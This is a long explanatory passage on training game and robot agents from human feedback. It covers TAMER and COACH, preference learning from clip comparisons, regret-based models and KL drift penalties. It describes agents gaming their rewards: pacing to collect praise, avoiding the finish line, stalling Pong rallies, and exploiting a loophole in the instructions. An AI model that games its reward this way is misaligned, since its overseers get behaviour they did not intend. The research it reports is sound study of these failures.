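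TAMER works badly with such feedback because it treats each press as a measurement of how good an action is. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. The robot correctly stayed still when it was shown both objects, but when they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward. The single press was a weaker signal than the earlier burst, so the model lowered its prediction for staying still until driving forward had the higher score.

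Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as a comparison with what the agent usually does. The mathematical name for this comparison is the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking it now − average value of what the policy would do here

In both terms, "value" means the expected return. Suppose an agent is behind a slower car, where ramming is worth 0, waiting is worth 4 and a clean pass is worth 10. If the agent always rams, waiting has an advantage of +4 and deserves praise. Once the agent always passes cleanly, waiting has an advantage of −6 and deserves a scolding. The clean pass then has an advantage of 0, because it's what the agent already does. A trainer who bases praise on the advantage can therefore reward rough improvements first and withdraw the praise later.

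COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly, without a model that predicts the feedback. Positive feedback makes the recent actions more likely in similar situations, negative feedback makes them less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. To allow for reaction time, the program applies each press to what the agent was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and less strongly to the actions before that.

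If people gave feedback equal to the advantage, the pacing loop would disappear. In any state, the advantages of a policy's own choices average to zero, so no policy can gain reward by repeating itself. The trainer in the example kept praising the step back after it had become routine, so the feedback no longer matched the advantage.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between two objects, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and used techniques from animal training, so the comparison shows what an expert can do with COACH but is not evidence about ordinary players.

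COACH's guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests, because it assumes that the trainer's feedback matches the advantage. To give such feedback, the trainer needs a good idea of what the agent would otherwise have done. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original algorithm also ignores the discount factor. If the trainer gives an ordinary reward for each step, the agent may therefore settle on a policy that puts too much weight on the distant future.

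Their version, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback from later in an episode. They proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback: a reward for each step, a judgement of whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. The proofs assume consistent trainers, and with step-by-step rewards the agent may reach only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. With those rewards, the agent also learns to maximise the total the trainer gives, so under the scolding and praise in the pacing example, its best policy would still be to pace.

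Researchers then extended both methods to agents that play from screen images. *Deep TAMER* (2017) tested one on Atari Bowling with nine trainers. After seven minutes of training, the agents scored higher on average than their trainers, and after fifteen, they scored higher than an expert player. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used Deep COACH to train agents to complete tasks in Minecraft with ten to fifteen minutes of live feedback. They first trained part of the network to compress images without human help, so the feedback only had to teach the agents what to do. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called the Deep COACH tests "simplistic toy problems".

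TAMER is still in use. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) studied whether a trainer's tone of voice could help teach an agent. It used TAMER's method of dividing credit among recent actions and, like TAMER, considered only immediate feedback.

### Weighting style against the task

A studio that doesn't want a trainer to watch every run can instead add a reward model's output to the game's reward. Aytemiz and colleagues did this in the navigation task from *Acting with Style*, and Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the experiment in more detail.

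The agent was a circle that had to get round two walls to reach a goal. Its reward favoured speed, so it took the shortest path and scraped along the walls. A character moving like that would look broken in a game like *Bleeding Edge*, the team-based action game Microsoft Research used to illustrate the problem. The researchers wanted the agent to take a more central path, closer to a person's.

The researchers first tried a hand-written penalty for being near a wall, but when they weighted it too heavily, the agent swung out too far. They then switched to clips of the agent's paths, starting with an agent that could already reach the goal. In each round, they compared pairs of clips to update a style model, then trained the agent further on the task and style rewards together. The agent behaved as they wanted after 50 comparisons.

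The clips replaced the hand-written formula, but the researchers still had to decide how much style should count. Suppose the agent loses a point for every second it takes, and the style model gives each route a total score. In this invented example, the best route depends on how many points each unit of style is worth:

| Route | Seconds taken | Style score | Best if a unit of style is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
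| Along the wall | 10 | 0 | Under 0.67 points |
| Through the middle | 12 | 3 | 0.67 to 4 points |
| Far from the walls | 16 | 4 | 4 to 11 points |
| Waits in the open until time runs out | 60 | 8 | Over 11 points |

A designer can't know in advance that 3 is a good weight and 12 a disastrous one. The failure in the last row happened in the real experiment, where an agent trained with a badly chosen weight went to the point furthest from the walls and ignored the goal.

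Aytemiz and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a scheduler that adjusts it during training. The designer sets the worst acceptable performance, such as 15 seconds to reach the goal. The scheduler gives style its full weight while the agent is as fast as it was at the start, and reduces it linearly to zero as the agent slows to the limit. If the agent began at 10 seconds and the full weight is 4, then at 12 seconds the weight is 2.4, and at 15 seconds only speed counts. The designer therefore sets a limit they can interpret, instead of a ratio such as four parts style to one part task.

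The researchers tested five limits. With the strictest, which allowed no loss of task reward, the agent stayed close to the walls. As they relaxed the limit, the agent moved further out, and its task reward fell toward each limit but stayed above it. This is a practical way to train for a brief with separate pass marks, provided that a program can measure the requirement that sets the limit, as it can with lap time but not with fairness.

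The Microsoft Research team also used a form of potential-based shaping, subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current one. The agent then kept its task reward high and showed more of the style. This is puzzling because exact potential-based shaping shouldn't let style compete with the task, yet the agent clearly gave up speed for style. A missing discount factor may explain this, since the team describes the subtraction without one. If they computed it that way, the terms don't quite cancel, and with a discount factor of 0.99, about a hundredth of the original style reward still counts. Or the team may have stopped training before the effect of the shaping had worn off. A studio that copies the method should test the trade-off by experiment, since the theory of potential-based shaping doesn't explain it.

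The researchers acted as the designer and measured success by the average distance from the nearest wall and the time taken. No outside designers or players judged the result, and Microsoft Research lists a user study as future work. The experiment shows that the method can teach an agent a style that the researchers had in mind and could measure.

A more recent experiment did include human judges, though with a simulated off-road robot instead of a game character. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of paths to a goal. People chose the better path in each pair and ticked reasons, such as "smoothness" or "safe clearance". The researchers trained a reward model on the answers and added its output to the task reward with a fixed weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

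With the task reward alone, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 67.5% of runs. Adding a reward model trained only on the choices made no real difference, at 66.7% with the lower weight and 65.0% with the higher. The gains came from training the reward model to predict the ticked reasons as well as the choices, and from regularisation, which discouraged it from giving very large rewards or rewards that jump from one step to the next. With both, success rose to 78.3% at the lower weight and 73.3% at the higher. With regularisation alone, it was 75.0% and 81.7%.

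Three people also compared paths without knowing which agent had produced them. At the lower weight, they chose the paths from the simplest reward model 33% of the time and those from the version with both improvements 67% of the time. At the higher weight, the figures were 23% and 80%. Three judges are too few to show how people in general would choose, but the simplest model was the weakest by both their choices and the success rates. If a style reward doesn't capture what people liked, adjusting its weight, or asking a language model to set the weight, won't fix it.

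### Choosing from ready-made styles

Designers don't have to choose a weight if engineers train a range of agents in advance. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) took this approach in *MarioMix*, a tool for a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* They wrote 11 reward functions by hand and trained one policy with each. The policies differ in how fast they move through the level and in whether they fight enemies, collect coins or jump a lot.

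The designer divides a level into three, five or ten segments, then watches short clips of two policies side by side and picks one for each segment. If neither is right, the designer can ask for a policy similar to one of them, or play the level and have the tool find the closest match. The tool measures how often each policy uses each action and visits each part of the game, and looks for the smallest difference between policies or between a policy and the designer's play. Every policy already exists, so the designer never has to wait for training, one of the main complaints in Jacob and colleagues' interviews.

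Two professional game developers with no academic background in machine learning each spent 40 to 60 minutes using the tool to create test players for three levels. They rated the results as having "some resemblance" or being "very similar" to what they had envisioned, the middle two of four options. Both said they would like such a tool for their own games. They preferred dividing each level into five segments, which gave clips averaging about five seconds, because the clips from ten segments were too short to judge.

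These answers are encouraging and come from the right kind of user, but only two users gave them, and both were rating behaviour they had put together themselves. Nobody else checked whether the test players behaved as intended.

MarioMix can also offer only behaviours that the 11 policies already produce. One developer wanted Mario to kill a Koopa Troopa, a turtle-like enemy, and then kick its shell into the remaining enemies. MarioMix couldn't find that behaviour even from a demonstration, because it compares how often actions happen, not their order.

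## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

A program can learn the whole reward from a person's choices between clips, ignoring the game's own reward instead of adding a style reward to it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Most later methods build on their algorithm.

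### Play, ask, fit, train

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts the recorded play into clips of one to two seconds and picks pairs to show a person.
3. The person chooses the better clip, calls the pair a tie, or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
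4. The program updates the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far, and the agent goes on playing.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for answers. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons used clips of an untrained agent pressing buttons more or less at random. The rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on.

In an Atari run of 50 million steps, the person sees about 0.5% of the play, as 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips.

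Clip length is a compromise because people need a moment to work out what is happening in even a short clip, but beyond a certain length, their answering time grows in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest length at which answering time grew this way. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips. MarioMix's testers wanted longer clips than Christiano and colleagues used, so the right length probably depends on the game and on what the judge is looking for.

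### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives every step of a clip a number, and the clip's total is the sum of those numbers. To turn two totals into a prediction about a person's choice, the program uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals of clips A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = exp(R(A)) ÷ [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose clip A has a total reward of 2.0 and clip B a total reward of 1.0. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other in the same way.

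Training the reward model means making the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the program computes a loss:

loss = −[μ ln P(person prefers A) + (1 − μ) ln P(person prefers B)]

where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 if they called it a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all the comparisons. No single choice reveals which of a clip's 25 steps made it better, but over thousands of pairs, the steps that keep turning up in winning clips end up with higher rewards.

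People also press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Under the plain formula, if A's total is 10 points higher and the person chooses B by accident, the loss is about 10, and training will distort the network's other predictions to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The prediction in the first example becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or 71%. No prediction can fall below 5%, so no single mistake can add more than about 3 to the loss.

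### Choosing which clips to show

Most pairs of clips would teach the reward model little, because it can already predict the answer. To find more useful pairs, the program trains a group of three reward models, called an ensemble, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. It then trains the agent on the average of their rewards.

The three models should agree where the comparisons so far provide enough evidence. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows the person those on which the models disagree most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the person will prefer clip A, the pair is worth asking about. If all three predict 50%, the program skips the pair because the clips are probably about equally good.

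Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by model disagreement a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that the models disagree about strange or confusing clips, which people also find hard to judge.

### The missing constant

No number of comparisons between equal-length clips can determine whether a constant should be added to the reward for every step. In the example with totals of 2.0 and 1.0, suppose the reward model adds 0.1 per step. Each clip has 25 steps, so the totals rise to 4.5 and 3.5. The gap is still 1.0, so the prediction is still 73%, and the comparisons fit both versions equally well.

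This is harmless if every stretch of play lasts the same time, because every policy gains the same amount, but it matters a great deal in a game that can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses a point for every step it takes to reach a goal. The best policy is to get there quickly. If every step earns two points more, the agent gains a point per step, and the best policy is never to arrive. A racing agent trained on the altered reward would avoid the finish line, even though that reward predicted every human choice as well as the original did.

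Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling their Atari agents when they lost a life or when a game was over, so each agent experienced one continuous game. They said that endings give away information about the task, and they wanted the agents to learn only from people. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is part of why other researchers give their tasks a fixed length. In their tests on small grid-based tasks that could end early, the standard method performed catastrophically without some fix. A studio whose races end at a finish line also has to deal with this problem, for example by training on stretches of fixed length.

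### Seven Atari games without a score

To test the algorithm, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games without giving them the score, and covered the part of the screen that displayed it. The judges were contractors who got a one- or two-sentence description of each game and were told to play it for five minutes before starting. They took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips.

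For each game, the researchers trained one agent on 5,500 human comparisons. They compared it with agents trained on the real score and agents trained on synthetic labels, in which a program always picked the clip that earned more points. They averaged the results for these other agents over three runs but had only one run per game with human labels, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

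On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer synthetic labels. Training on synthetic labels came close to training on the real score in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved the agents a lot but never matched training on the real score.

Human judges got their best result in Enduro, a racing game that rewards the player for passing other cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever passes a car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing one. Their judgements worked as reward shaping, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm.

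The worst result was in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colour and dodging enemies. The agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level. The researchers suggest this is because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

These tests measured success by the hidden score, and the instructions given to the contractors closely matched what earned points. The tests are good evidence that a few hours of comparisons can replace a score in some games. Like Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, they don't show whether an agent can learn a style that no score measures.

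### Keeping level with other cars

Christiano and colleagues did try to teach a few behaviours that had no score. One was to stay alongside other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars "for a substantial fraction of the episode", though changes in the background confused it.

Training an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro is much closer to what a game designer needs. The game's own reward is for overtaking, so an agent that stays level must have learned to do so from the comparisons.

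The evidence is thinner than for the other games, though. The researchers gave the feedback and judged the outcome themselves, and published videos. They didn't report what fraction of the time the agent stayed level, or ask anyone else whether it did. They could easily have measured some of this, for example by counting the cars the agent passed and the cars that passed it.

The written instructions for this behaviour also contain a loophole. Under them, judges should prefer clips in which the agent stays even with other cars, but "not having any around is OK too". An agent could therefore satisfy the instructions by finding an empty stretch of road and staying there. It would also pass the count of overtakes, so a test would need to measure how long the agent spends next to another car.

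### The Pong agent that wouldn't finish a point

The researchers also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The labels in this test were synthetic, so human error can't explain the failure. The likely cause is that an untrained agent misses the ball constantly but rarely scores, so early clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little about winning a point. Once the agent stopped missing, it faced situations that the reward model had learned almost nothing about, and no new clips were being labelled to correct the model.

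Such an agent could have a flat training curve and a high predicted reward, so it might pass the first two tests of convergence and still be useless as an opponent. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. In 2018, some of the same researchers returned to failures of this kind in Atari games. Starting the agent from recordings of human play is another way to get useful clips early.

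### What the convergence theorems prove

The 2017 experiments came with no proof that the algorithm learns behaviour the judge prefers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves, under strict assumptions, that a related algorithm does.

In each round, their algorithm estimates the judge's reward from the comparisons so far, then adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise where the comparisons have revealed less. It trains a policy on the noisy reward, and the judge then compares a run of the new policy with a run of the previous one. The noise makes the agent try things that the current estimate may undervalue.

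The theorems concern the policy's shortfall, the difference between its expected return and the best possible one, both measured by the judge's true reward. They hold with high probability:

- Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to √T. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This doesn't guarantee that the last policy is a good one.
- A variant that only explores, without trying to do well along the way, does give a guarantee about the policy it finally outputs. That policy's shortfall also shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

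The assumptions about the judge are demanding. The judge must have one fixed reward in mind and must choose between whole runs of play exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. These assumptions rule out circular preferences, standards that change as the agent improves, and a pool of players with different tastes. The judge's reward must also be a weighted sum of features that the engineers have already listed. They could list lap times and positions for "hard to beat", but a complete list of features for "fair" would already solve most of the problem that Sony's team faced.

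The theorems also assume that the training algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, which is far from certain in a modern video game. The researchers tested their method on the task of balancing a pole on a simulated cart, using synthetic labels.

The guarantee is weaker when the judge is nearly always right. If a person picks the better run 99 times out of 100, their answers show which run is better but give little information about how much better. The bound on the total shortfall contains a factor of √κ, where κ is 4 if the runs are always equally good and about 150 if their total rewards can differ by 5.

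In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two runs grows, but a tired judge can press the wrong key however large the gap is. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, describe formally proving convergence under noisy labels as an open challenge across the field. They cite research in which labellers disagreed about 25% of the time, close to the 21% among people who compared Gran Turismo agents. Disagreement isn't always error, but earlier work found that training can suffer seriously when even 10% of labels are wrong.

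Their own method, SARA, splits up the pairs instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. It puts all the preferred clips in one set and all the rejected clips in another, then trains a network to tell the sets apart. The agent's reward is based on how closely its play resembles the preferred set as a whole. On simulated control tasks, SARA's results stayed steady as the researchers raised the share of wrong labels from 0% to 20%, whereas other methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. One drawback of splitting the pairs is that a poor clip counts as preferred if it beat a terrible one.

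### Do people add up the reward in a clip?

The 2017 algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this and gave the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the second car loses points, for the scrape, yet most people would probably say the second clip shows better driving.

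Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones available. When chance plays no part in what happens,

regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end)

where the value of a situation is the return a perfect player could still get from it. With some invented numbers, the two models disagree completely:

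| Clip | Value at the start | Rewards in the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −50 | 60 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 9 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

The clip of the car heading for the wall has a total reward of 0 and the clip of the escape has −1, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car heading for the wall. If the formula uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the escape.

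The difference also matters when luck is involved. Suppose a racing agent can hold its position, which is worth 0, or dive for a gap. Half the time the dive works, and half the time it causes a crash worth −10. On average, diving is better than holding position if a successful dive is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. A judge who looks only at results and always picks the better one will rank a successful dive first, holding position second and a crash last in both cases, so the studio can't learn from these comparisons whether its agent should dive. A judge who looks at decisions will treat the lucky dive and the unlucky one alike, and will prefer either both or neither to holding position.

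Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, judgements based on regret always contain enough information to recover the best policy, while judgements based on total reward sometimes don't, as the dive and the missing constant show. They also collected real preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and rewards learned by assuming that people judge by regret produced better policies.

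A weakness of regret is that it assumes the judge can recognise the best play. Someone new to the game may see only that the car got past, and not know, as an experienced driver might, that waiting one more corner was the better choice. The delivery game was simple and the participants had learned its scoring rules, so the results are weak evidence of how players judge a busy race.

People's habits are not fixed either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices follow whichever model the algorithm assumes, without changing what they wanted. They again used the delivery game and taught participants its scoring rules. They tried three things:

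- Showing each clip's total reward or regret next to it moved people's choices towards that measure. A studio can't do this, since it would need to know the reward already.
- Teaching people to work out one of the two measures also changed their choices. When people then judged a different game, the training in total reward carried over but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the people trained in regret did report more trouble concentrating.
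- Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some of the measures in some settings.

Choices that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward. Rewards learned from people trained in regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people, but training people in total reward gave comparatively poor results.

The 2017 study told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and not to worry about how the agent got into its situation. This pushed them, perhaps unintentionally, towards judging clips by total reward. Even so, the contractors comparing Enduro clips favoured progress towards passing a car before any pass had earned a point, which looks more like judging decisions than adding up points. A studio should therefore treat the wording of its question as part of the experiment and keep it the same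 throughout.

If people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes total reward, the reward model learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, a quantity called the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when this quantity is used as a reward. In the ideal case it does no harm, because the best action in any situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. A policy that always picks the best action therefore gets the highest possible return. But the comparisons still don't determine the constant added to every value. If the model's values are all slightly too high, an agent in a game that can end may again gain by never finishing.

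### Getting by with fewer comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues thought there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further, because labelling already cost about as much as computing. Training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. But a studio that wants one lead designer's judgement is limited by that designer's time, so researchers have kept looking for ways to ask for fewer comparisons.

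Many of these methods choose more carefully which clips people compare. *SENIOR* (2025) lists three earlier approaches: picking clips on which reward models disagree, clips that show very different situations, or clips from the agent's recent play, so that people don't waste time on behaviour it has already abandoned. To guide exploration, SENIOR also gives the agent extra reward for reaching situations that it has rarely visited and that people seem to like, which should produce more clips worth asking about.

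*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines feedback from several unreliable trainers and asks them about the actions on which their input would be most useful. Its agents learned faster from the same amount of feedback, especially in environments with little randomness, but the feedback was simulated. *UBP2* (2026) has the agent learn how its environment works while it learns the reward, and explore where it is most uncertain. For a stricter test of efficiency, the agent starts without recorded play, demonstrations or a ready-made reward model.

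Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons needed by requesting them in batches. Their improved algorithm collects many pairs of runs before asking for any judgments, then picks a set of pairs that are informative together, since questions about similar runs would mostly repeat one another. Several judges can answer at the same time. In the pole-balancing test, this version needed far fewer comparisons than the basic one and reached the highest reward.

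*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for game agents. The researchers first trained a network on 600 recorded games of Car Racing, a simple game seen from above, to simulate the game. A real person then drove in the simulation for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives in about an hour. To drive, the agent tries many sequences of actions in the simulation and uses the one with the highest predicted reward.

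The researchers also tried having the person label single steps as good, neutral or unsafe. After the first 20 minutes of feedback, comparisons gave considerably higher scores than labels for the same feedback time. However, comparisons alone did not clearly keep the car off the grass.

To fix that, the person also marked whether either clip was unsafe, much as people ticked reasons in Nayak and colleagues' robot experiment. If the person preferred a clip for safety, because the other car drove onto the grass, the program set the target probability for that choice at 100%. If they preferred it for any other reason, the target was 75%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.1 in total reward gives a probability of 75%, but no gap gives 100%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two clips.

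With these targets, the car slowed down for corners and spent significantly less time on the grass, but its score was lower. On average, each comparison took less than a second longer. A designer could use the same method to make fairness count for more than speed, as long as the judges can say which clips are unfair.

The method depends heavily on correct answers about unsafe clips. When the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers for pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, the agent trained with safety marks still drove fairly well and kept off the grass. When they falsified answers about unsafe clips, the agent still worked to some extent with 10% of them wrong but failed beyond 15%. One person gave most of the feedback and a second labeller repeated part of it, so the study shows what an agent can learn from an hour of one careful person's feedback, but not whether other players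 would like the way the car drives.

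## Imitating human players first, then refining by preference

Christiano and colleagues could start with an Atari agent that pressed buttons more or less at random, because in those games even random play sometimes hits a ball or shoots an enemy. In a modern 3D game, random play achieves almost nothing. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses *Bleeding Edge*, where each match begins with a run across a small island to one of three jump pads. A direct run takes about ten seconds, but an agent acting at random never reaches a pad.

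Suppose a designer wants the agent to use the left pad. If the agent started untrained, every pair of clips would show a character twitching near its starting point, and a judge could honestly answer only "equal" or "can't tell". If the agent had first learned to imitate human players and reached the left pad in 30% of runs, 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of randomly chosen pairs would include exactly one run that reached it, and the judge would have a clear choice in those pairs.

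The problem is worse when people have to interact with the agent live. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that without imitation, its agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense", so people could hardly interact with them, let alone give useful feedback. Training on recordings of human play produces a starting policy that already does many of the things people do, both good and bad, so preference training only has to select among them.

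### Four stages of training

Jelley and colleagues borrowed their procedure from the training of large language models:

1. **Broad imitation.** The network receives the screen images from recorded games and learns to predict the player's next action. The loss for each moment is −ln(probability the policy gave to the action the player took), which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 3.0 for 5%. The agent copies beginners and troublemakers along with everyone else.
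2. **Fine-tuning.** Training continues with the same loss on a smaller set of recordings, chosen because the play is better or closer to the task.
3. **Reward model.** The agent plays, judges compare the runs, and the program fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The model starts from a copy of the agent's own network, which can already make sense of the screen.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent plays on, and the algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward model's output, usually with a penalty for drifting from the imitated policy.

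The last stage, reinforcement learning, also corrects a weakness of imitation. A policy trained by imitation makes small errors, which lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in those situations.

### How strong the drift penalty should be

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision, it is

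drift = sum over all actions of π(a) × ln[π(a) ÷ π₀(a)]

where π₀(a) is the probability that the imitated policy takes action *a*, and π(a) is the new policy's probability. The drift is zero if the two policies match. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

where β is the weight of the penalty. For one decision, the best policy has a simple form: multiply each imitated probability by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

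A hypothetical racing agent is behind a slower car. In the recordings, people wait 70% of the time, pass cleanly 29% of the time and cut across the grass 1% of the time. The reward model gives 0 for waiting and 1 for a clean pass. It was trained on hardly any clips of cars on the grass, and wrongly gives 2 for cutting across it.

| Penalty weight β | Waits | Passes cleanly | Cuts across the grass |
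|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 33% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 0.2 | under 1% | 16% | 83% |

If the penalty is too strong, the agent keeps driving like the average person in the recordings, and the judges' work is wasted. A penalty that is too weak lets the agent learn whatever behavior the reward model overrates, even if people rarely do it.

No value of β in this example gets the clean pass above about 63%. The penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward, but correcting the reward takes new comparisons that include cars on the grass. The penalty also discourages cheats and good ideas alike when few players attempt them, so it would hold the agent back from a brilliant move that the designer wanted but only 1% of players attempt.

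### Marking progress and mistakes in the playhouse

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind agent that followed typed instructions and answered questions in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. The training began with recordings of pairs of people, in which a "setter" made requests and a "solver" carried them out. The agent learned to imitate the solvers, and then people acted as setters for the agent. In some sessions, a second person watched, took over when the agent failed, and handed control back after finishing the task.

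Comparing two such sessions would have been hard because the rooms, requests and conversations all differed, so raters watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the setter asked the solver to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, raters marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They made about 14 marks per five-minute session, and more than 5.1 million in all. Most sessions had only one rater.

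The program turned the marks into comparisons between moments of the same session. A positive mark meant that the situation after it was better than the one before, and a negative mark meant that it was worse. The reward model learned from these comparisons to score every moment, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in that score. As in potential-based shaping, gains and losses cancel, so repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll adds nothing to the session's total, provided the score returns to its earlier value each time.

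A reward model could also learn to give high scores to tidy, purposeful movement regardless of what the setter had asked for. To prevent this, the researchers swapped in another session's instruction or another reply in about a third of cases, and trained the model to treat the result as wrong.

During reinforcement learning, the program replayed a recorded setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This meant people didn't have to sit through all of training, but a replayed setter can't answer questions, so the agent could not learn much about back-and-forth conversation.

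The researchers kept the agent close to human behaviour by training it on the human recordings throughout and adding the KL penalty. They found they needed the penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak, with a weight of just 0.001.

People tested the agents by giving them instructions in live five-minute sessions and judging whether they succeeded. The agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another, so people in the same role must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained by imitation alone did significantly worse and took longer, but its live success rate appears only as an unlabelled bar in a chart.

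For one task, building towers, DeepMind printed all the figures:

| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitation alone | 28% |
| After one round of feedback and reinforcement learning | 57% |
| After a second round | 72% |
| People | 61% |

Raters judged these attempts from recordings. The team collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent before the first round and another 66,000 with the improved agent before the second. The second reward model learned from both sets, so the extra gain could come from fresher feedback or simply from more of it.

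Reinforcement learning improved the agent more than further imitation would have. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the imitation agent stopped improving after roughly 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning about doubled its success rate, and the resulting agent also beat a network more than twice its size that had learned by imitation alone.

The researchers trained another agent on six scripted tests, in which a program decided when it had succeeded. That agent did well on those tests but poorly on 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. A studio that saw only the scripted scores would have picked the wrong agent. The gap is not entirely due to who did the judging, because the scripts also covered a much narrower range of requests than people make.

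The playhouse is the stronger of the two cases because real people both supplied the feedback and judged the result. They judged whether the agent did as they asked, but nobody rated whether it was pleasant company or did the job in a particular style.

The marks also favour short-term progress. An agent may learn to avoid a step that raters usually mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to the goal. For example, it might refuse to take down a crooked tower when the setter wants a straight one. The project also drew on more than 25 years of recorded interaction with hundreds of people, far more than a studio could collect for one character.

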